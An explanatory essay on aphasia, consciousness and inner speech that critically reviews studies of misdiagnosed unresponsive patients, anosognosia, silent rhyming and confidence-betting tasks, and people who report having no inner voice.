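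Doctors divide the minimally conscious state into "minus" and "plus". They class patients as "plus" if they follow commands or produce words, and as having emerged from the state if they communicate reliably or use objects properly. A fully conscious person with global aphasia could fail to follow any command and be diagnosed as "minus". If they were also paralysed or very weak, doctors might conclude that they were not conscious at all. Koch notes that doctors may begin discussing with the family within days whether to withdraw life support, so the mistake could be fatal.

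Brain scans can reveal consciousness in people who cannot move. Adrian Owen, a neuroscientist then at Cambridge, scanned the brain of a woman who had been unresponsive since a traffic accident. He asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house, and her brain activity resembled that of healthy people imagining the same things. Koch says about a quarter of patients who seem unresponsive are in fact conscious. But tests like Owen's require the patient to understand the instructions, so they would miss a conscious person with severe comprehension problems.

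Research on recovery has a similar weakness. Aubinet and colleagues describe a study by Sokoliuk and colleagues of patients who did not obey commands soon after a brain injury. Those whose brains responded more strongly to the structure of phrases and sentences tended to have better outcomes three and six months later. This could mean that language helps consciousness return, but a brain that can still process sentences is also likely to have suffered less damage. Some patients diagnosed as unresponsive show a brain response to sentences with nonsensical endings, but Aubinet and colleagues point out that these patients may have been conscious all along.

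Doctors can reduce the risk of misdiagnosis by looking for behaviour that does not depend on words. A patient may follow a moving object with their eyes, reach for a place that hurts, or use a comb correctly when handed one. Examiners can also demonstrate what they want, as Ivanova and colleagues did when they used gestures to help explain their task to S.A. and P.R., who could not have followed complicated spoken instructions.

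For patients who do not move, researchers can measure how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is, or check whether the brain detects a change in a pattern of tones. Neither test requires the patient to understand words. The tone test can miss conscious patients who cannot hear well or keep paying attention, so a negative result does not prove that a patient is unconscious. When a scan shows extensive damage to the left hemisphere, a patient's failure to squeeze a hand on command may be due to impaired language rather than a lack of consciousness.

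## Inner speech and self-knowledge after language loss

People with severe aphasia generally remain conscious, and some can still do arithmetic or judge whether a pictured event makes sense. It is less clear how well they can think about themselves. A person might see and feel as before but find it harder to notice their own mistakes or understand how a stroke has changed them. Some researchers think this kind of reflection relies on language, especially inner speech. They accept that people can have experiences without language, so they aren't claiming that all consciousness depends on it.

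### What Morin and Skipper predict

*Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) cites the psychologist Alain Morin for the view that inner speech is necessary for self-awareness. Someone who has snapped at a colleague, for example, might silently say "I was rude because I'm tired", which gives them a description of their own behaviour to agree or disagree with.

Morin's evidence includes questionnaires that he and Famira Racy gave to healthy adults. According to Aubinet and colleagues, measures of self-awareness, such as how much attention people pay to themselves, statistically accounted for a link between inner speech and self-regulation. This would be expected if talking to oneself made people more self-aware and self-awareness helped them control their behaviour. But people who pay a lot of attention to themselves may simply notice more of their inner speech.

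In 2022 the neuroscientist Jeremy Skipper proposed a model called HOLISTIC, short for "Higher Order Language and Inner Speech To 'I' Consciousness". In this model, language helps to produce and maintain self-awareness and influences ordinary experiences such as seeing. Skipper treats the causes of consciousness as partial contributors, none of which has to be necessary or sufficient.

If inner speech is necessary for self-awareness, people who lose it should stop reflecting on themselves until it returns, and one clear exception would refute the claim. Skipper's model predicts only that they will reflect less well, and that their other experiences may change somewhat. A patient who reflects normally would not refute the model, because something else might be compensating for the lost speech. To test it, researchers need to compare people with otherwise similar brain damage and see whether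 those who lost more inner speech know less about themselves.

### Measuring inner speech in people who cannot describe it

Researchers usually test inner speech by asking people to judge rhymes silently. Langland-Hassan, Gauker and colleagues (2017), in *Metacognitive deficits in categorization tasks in a population with impaired inner speech*, showed people pairs of pictures and asked whether the names rhymed. Half of the rhyming pairs had endings that were spelled differently, such as "box" and "socks", so people could not find the answer by picturing the written words. People answered by touching a tick, a cross or a question mark on a screen.

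Nine people with aphasia averaged 20.8 correct answers out of 40, compared with 37.2 for 11 healthy people. Guessing would give about 20. But the researchers counted "don't know" as wrong, so someone who knew half the answers and answered "don't know" to the rest would score about the same as someone who guessed every time.

People can also have trouble with inner speech while speaking fairly well. Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues found in *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* (2015) that even patients who could usually name objects aloud were very bad at judging rhymes silently. The same patients averaged 8.7 out of 10 when they heard the words, so they had not forgotten what a rhyme was.

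Failing the test does not show which ability someone has lost. To judge a rhyme from pictures, a person has to find two words, call up their sounds, remember both and compare them. Trouble with any of these steps would lower the score. Showing written words instead would remove the need to find them, but then a reading problem could cause the failure. Langland-Hassan and his co-authors define inner speech as whatever silent use of language the task requires.

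Another method is to ask people with aphasia about their inner speech. Mackenzie Fama and colleagues showed them pictures and asked whether they could say each name in their heads. Aubinet and colleagues report that the answers matched how well people did on other tasks that required retrieving the sounds of the same words. This is good evidence that many people with aphasia can report on their inner speech. But the patients whose reports were unreliable also had worse language and were worse at recognising their errors. Asking therefore works least well with these patients, whose cases would be the most informative about whether self-knowledge needs inner speech.

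### Patients who do not know they have aphasia

Some people with aphasia believe that they are speaking normally. This is a form of anosognosia, or unawareness of one's own deficit after brain damage. Skipper estimates that it affects 20 to 25 per cent of patients with left-hemisphere damage. A person with anosognosia may not know in general that they have trouble finding words, may not notice a wrong word when they say it, or may not expect to make mistakes on a task they are about to attempt.

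In *Anosognosia and self-correction of naming errors in aphasia*, Dean, Della Sala and colleagues studied the first two forms in 48 Italian and British patients. They used a picture-based questionnaire to find out whether patients knew about their difficulties. Patients pointed to a scale from 0 (no trouble) to 3 (a major problem) to rate how much trouble they had with each of 14 everyday activities involving language. Relatives or professional carers rated the patients on the same scale. Four extra questions with obvious answers identified anyone who had not understood the task.

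The researchers classed patients as unaware if their total was more than 13 points below their carers' total. Eleven patients (23 per cent) were unaware, three were borderline and 34 were fully aware. In an earlier study with the same questionnaire, 18.9 per cent were unaware. So most people with aphasia know that they have a problem with language.

Patients with more severe aphasia were more likely to be unaware, but this is partly a result of how the questionnaire works. A patient whose carers gave a total of 12 could not be classed as unaware, even if the patient reported no difficulties.

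To test whether patients noticed their errors, Dean and colleagues asked them to name 40 drawings. They counted any sign that a patient was trying to correct a wrong answer, such as another attempt, a description of the object or a comment like "No, I can't get this one". On average, patients showed such signs after 56 per cent of their errors. The researchers then compared both kinds of awareness with other abilities.

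| Form of awareness | Understanding single words | Naming pictures | Working out a non-verbal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to correct errors | Related | Not related | Not related |
| Rating one's difficulties as carers do | Not related | Related | Weak evidence of a link |

According to one theory, people monitor their speech by listening to it, much as they listen to someone else, which would explain the link between comprehension and correcting errors. A man who calls a spoon a "fork" has to understand what he said to realise it was wrong. The theory also holds that people can check a word silently before they say it, so inner speech could help them catch errors. But Dean and colleagues did not measure inner speech.

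Aubinet and colleagues cite this study as evidence that language disorders impair metacognition, but they mention only the results about correcting errors. The other results complicate their argument, because patients who understood words poorly were no worse at judging their own difficulties once the researchers accounted for naming ability. Patients who successfully corrected more of their errors rated their difficulties more accurately. They may have learned about their difficulties by correcting themselves, or attempted corrections mainly when they knew they would succeed.

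A later study did find a link between self-knowledge and understanding words. In *Intellectual awareness of naming abilities in people with chronic post-stroke aphasia*, van der Stelt, Fama and colleagues (2021) asked 53 people to rate how well they could name things, and compared the ratings with their scores on naming tests. Those who judged themselves inaccurately or inconsistently tended to do worse on tasks involving word meanings, such as deciding which category something belongs to.

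The two studies' results may differ because van der Stelt and colleagues left out people with severe comprehension problems and compared patients' ratings with test scores instead of carers' opinions. Some of their patients underestimated their own naming ability, but they did know that something was wrong.

Losing the meanings of words could also make people misjudge whether they have named something correctly, without affecting their ability to reflect. Someone who no longer knows the difference between a sheep and a goat may call a goat a sheep and be satisfied with the answer, having checked it as well as anyone could with the same knowledge of animals.

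None of these results shows that losing inner speech causes anosognosia. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* reports a more direct test, which found no strong evidence that patients' awareness of their aphasia was related to how often they reported inner speech. Only two participants were unaware enough to count as having anosognosia, so the study could easily have missed a connection.

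### Betting on one's own answers

The experiment that best fits Morin's view is the one by Langland-Hassan and colleagues, in which the nine people who had failed the silent rhyming test also judged their own performance on a sorting game. It required no talking. On each turn:

1. The player saw five pictures and chose the four that went together.
2. The player touched a smiling, neutral or frowning face to show how confident they were.
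3. The player either took one token and moved on, or picked another picture to match the four, winning three tokens if it was right and losing three if it was wrong.

To earn as many tokens as possible, a player should have continued only when more than two-thirds sure of winning. The bet therefore measures confidence without relying on the faces. Psychologists have used similar games to study whether monkeys know when they are uncertain.

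The game had three kinds of puzzle. In the first, the four pictures shared a visible feature, such as being large green circles. In the second, they belonged to the same scene, such as a picnic. In the third, they belonged to a more abstract category. For example, a tree, an elephant, a fish and a bird are all living things, but a vase is not.

The people with aphasia took longer but sorted the pictures about as accurately as the healthy group. They also judged their own answers about as well as the healthy group did when the pictures shared a visible feature or belonged to one scene. But on the abstract puzzles, their confidence matched their success on 70 per cent of turns, compared with 88 per cent for the healthy group. Their bets showed the same difference.

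Langland-Hassan and colleagues suggest that healthy people hear a phrase such as "living beings" in their heads when they find the answer, and take this as a sign that they are right. A mental image could serve as a similar sign for the other puzzles, since people can picture a green circle or a picnic. This would explain why the patients had trouble with only one kind of puzzle.

The study included only nine patients. It compared two groups, and did not show that the patients with the worst inner speech were the worst at judging themselves. Brain damage may also have affected something else that the abstract puzzles require. Six of the nine had Broca's aphasia, which often involves damage to the lower part of the frontal lobe. Van der Stelt and colleagues found that damage towards the front of this area was associated with poor awareness of naming ability.

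Another weakness is that a player who always touched the smiling face would get a score equal to their sorting accuracy, so good sorters would seem to know themselves well even if they never considered whether they were right. The two groups sorted about equally well, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference in scores. But with so few players, a small difference in sorting could have gone unnoticed and contributed to it.

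Even if the explanation is right, the patients had lost only a little self-knowledge. They could still tell fairly well when they had solved a puzzle, and on two kinds of puzzle they could tell about as well as anyone else. This counts against the claim that inner speech is necessary for metacognition, as does the evidence that infants monitor their own uncertainty. The patients' results are compatible with Skipper's weaker claim.

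### Memoirs of aphasia

People who have recovered from aphasia describe a much larger loss. Tichborne and colleagues (2023) analysed autobiographical accounts by people with aphasia. As Aubinet and colleagues report, writers who described impaired inner speech called it "the key feature of their aphasia". They said it affected their thinking, their sense of self, their speech and how they understood their recovery.

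This is evidence about a person's sense of self, which sorting games cannot measure. Someone might solve puzzles correctly and still feel that they are no longer the same person. But people can also lose their job and most of their conversations after a stroke, and either loss could change their sense of self. The writers' belief that losing inner speech was responsible deserves some weight, though they could not observe what would have happened if they had kept it.

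People who write memoirs are also unusual because they have recovered enough language to write, or have had help. People who remain globally aphasic rarely leave such accounts, although their experiences would be the most relevant. By the time someone writes a memoir, their inner speech has usually returned at least in part, so they are describing a silent period with words they did not have then. Wittgenstein's doubt about Ballard's childhood memories applies here too, though less strongly to an adult remembering a recent stroke.

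The best-known account of this kind is by Jill Bolte Taylor, the neuroanatomist whose stroke Koch also discusses. In *Self-awareness deficits following loss of inner speech* (2009), Morin took her account to show that she became less aware of herself when her inner speech stopped.

Her account does not show that she lost self-awareness altogether. She remembered wondering how to communicate, which seems to require realising that she had something to say and could not say it. The bleed may also have affected her sense of herself in ways unrelated to inner speech. Koch's doubts about her memory of the events apply here too.

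Any memoir is limited as evidence that its writer lost self-awareness. Like Helen Keller, a writer who had stopped thinking about themselves could only infer this later from a gap in their memories. A writer who noticed the silence and was upset by it was reflecting on their own mind while their inner speech was impaired. Brother John, for example, knew throughout his attacks that his language had gone and would come back. If his inner speech had gone too, he was thinking about his condition without it.

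### Anosognosia without aphasia

People with intact language can still be unaware of a deficit. After a stroke in the right hemisphere, for example, a person may be unable to move their left arm yet insist that nothing is wrong with it. Azouvi and Peskine, in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*, note that this unawareness, called anosognosia, can make patients less motivated to take part in rehabilitation and often goes with a poor recovery.

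A person who denies being paralysed can usually talk about it fluently, so the ability to describe a problem is not enough to make someone aware of it. We therefore cannot infer from a patient's anosognosia (unawareness of their own deficit) that a loss of language caused it. Language may still help awareness in some cases, because different kinds of brain damage can cause anosognosia in different ways.

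Neurologists have associated anosognosia with the right hemisphere since Joseph Babinski's work on unawareness of paralysis, although *Defective Awareness of Person-Recognition Disorders Through Face, Voice and Name* notes that the association was later criticized. It may partly result from how researchers choose their patients. According to *Assessing Anosognosia in Apraxia of Common Tool-Use With the VATA-NAT*, studies of unawareness of paralysis typically exclude people with aphasia because they might not understand the questions. Most people with aphasia have left-hemisphere damage, so these studies leave out many of the patients who could show that anosognosia is also common after left-hemisphere damage. The association with the right hemisphere therefore doesn't show that language contributes little to self-knowledge.

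Unawareness is also often limited to one problem. Dean and colleagues note that researchers studying several kinds of brain injury have found little connection between knowing about one's difficulties and noticing individual errors. If inner speech supported self-knowledge in general, we would expect these abilities to decline together more often.

### Healthy people who report little inner speech

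Healthy people who rarely talk to themselves silently are useful to study because brain damage cannot explain the results. Nedergaard and Lupyan started with 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think, including whether they talk through problems in their heads. They recruited 46 of them who reported relatively little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot.

| Task | Less inner speech | More inner speech |
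|---|---|---|
| Remember five unrelated words in order | 3.7 words | 4.2 words |
| Recognise rhymes with similar spellings | 84 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Recognise rhymes with different spellings | 78 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Alternate between adding and subtracting without a cue | 93 per cent | 95 per cent |

The differences in memory and rhyming were statistically reliable, but the difference in arithmetic was not. People with less inner speech who talked aloud during the memory and rhyming tasks did about as well as people with more inner speech. This suggests that they had no general problem with words or memory, and that speaking aloud can partly substitute for inner speech.

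The people with less inner speech also did far better at rhyming than one would expect if they could not use words silently at all. So the silent rhyming test and a questionnaire about inner speech probably measure different things. A person may be able to call up the sound of a word when a task requires it but seldom do so otherwise.

Nedergaard and Lupyan did not test self-reflection, and many people in the first group had some inner speech. But people who say they have none, some of whom Nedergaard and Lupyan consulted when naming the condition "anendophasia", provide another kind of evidence. To realise that they have no inner voice, people have to consider how their own minds work and compare this with how others describe theirs. It is hard to see how they could do this if self-reflection required inner speech.

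Morin could reply that these people have inner speech but don't notice it. Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people who report little inner speech produce less of it or are less aware of producing it. Producing less would more simply explain their poorer memory for words. Morin could also say that they learned to reflect by talking to other people and no longer need words for it. That is plausible, but it would mean that language helps people develop self-awareness, not that inner speech maintains it.

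Inner speech may affect what people think about. The group with more inner speech reported practising future conversations and going back over past ones much more often. Someone who does this a lot might spend more time thinking about how they appear to others. Some thoughts seem to involve no words. When the psychologist Russell Hurlburt and his colleagues interrupted people at random moments and asked what was in their minds, about 22 per cent of the reports described a definite thought without words or images. One participant had been wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, without putting the question into words or picturing either vehicle.

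Researchers can also briefly block inner speech. To make silent self-talk difficult, Bastian and colleagues (2017) had people repeat "a-b-c" aloud during a memory task. These people reported mind wandering less often, while people shown written words, which were meant to encourage inner speech, reported it more often. Noticing that one's mind has wandered is a form of metacognition, so the result fits Morin's view. But Aubinet and colleagues point out that repeating letters might prevent mind wandering rather than stop people noticing it, and that written words might give people something to daydream about.

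### Whether language and consciousness support each other

Aubinet and colleagues think that language and consciousness partly depend on each other. They argue that people need to be conscious to understand complicated language, and that language affects both what people experience and how well they reflect on it. They do not claim that people without language are unconscious.

They have better evidence for the first half of this position. Makov and colleagues (2017) played speech to people who were awake or asleep, with syllables, words, phrases and sentences each recurring at a different regular rate. Brain activity followed all four rhythms in the people who were awake, but only the syllable rhythm in those who were asleep.

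Experiments with words that people cannot consciously see give similar results. Van Gaal and colleagues (2014) briefly showed people "not" or "very" and then "good" or "bad", hiding both words with other images. A visible word such as "murder" followed. The brain responded differently when the visible word did not fit the hidden phrase, as when "murder" followed "not bad", so it had apparently combined the two unseen words. Researchers have found much less evidence that people can unconsciously combine the words of a whole sentence.

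These experiments show that some uses of language depend on consciousness, which is the reverse of the claim that consciousness depends on language. Aubinet and colleagues draw their evidence that language influences consciousness from experiments in which words change what people see, from patients whose brain responses to language predict their recovery from coma, and from the studies of aphasia and inner speech.

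They also say that training patients in metacognition can improve their language, which would mean that self-reflection and language help each other. The evidence for this is thin. In *Metacognitive Treatment in Acquired Brain Injury and Its Applicability to Aphasia*, Wadams, Suting and colleagues (2022) reviewed 29 studies of such training. All but one reported an improvement on at least one measure, but a study with many measures will often find one by chance. Only five of the studies included people with aphasia, and Wadams and colleagues concluded that they could not yet say whether the training works for them.

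Aubinet and colleagues consider two other explanations of the evidence they review. One is that language contributes only to reflection, not to experience in general. This fits the aphasia studies well, since patients may misjudge their own abilities but still see and feel.

The other is that consciousness is connected with integration, the ability to combine separate pieces of information into one representation. Understanding a sentence requires a lot of this, because the listener must keep the beginning in mind until the end. On this view, a sleeping person fails to follow a story because the brain can no longer combine information over several seconds, and would also fail at a task that did not involve words. Damage that disrupted integration could impair both language and self-knowledge, even if neither depended on the other.

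Aubinet and colleagues reply that integration cannot be the whole explanation, because the brain can recognise speech sounds unconsciously, and this requires a good deal of integration. But in the version of the theory they discuss, we need consciousness only to combine information that is far enough apart in time, space or meaning. The parts of a speech sound are only fractions of a second apart, so the theory already predicts that an unconscious brain can combine them.

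A better test uses long patterns that do not involve language. In the tone experiments described earlier, the brains of unconscious adults could still detect local violations but generally not global ones. Makov and colleagues found something similar with speech. Because following a series of tones does not require words, this suggests that the sleeping brain fails to track sentences because they are long and complicated rather than because they are language. Researchers have yet to make the same comparison for self-knowledge in aphasia, by checking whether patients who misjudge themselves also have trouble combining nonverbal information.
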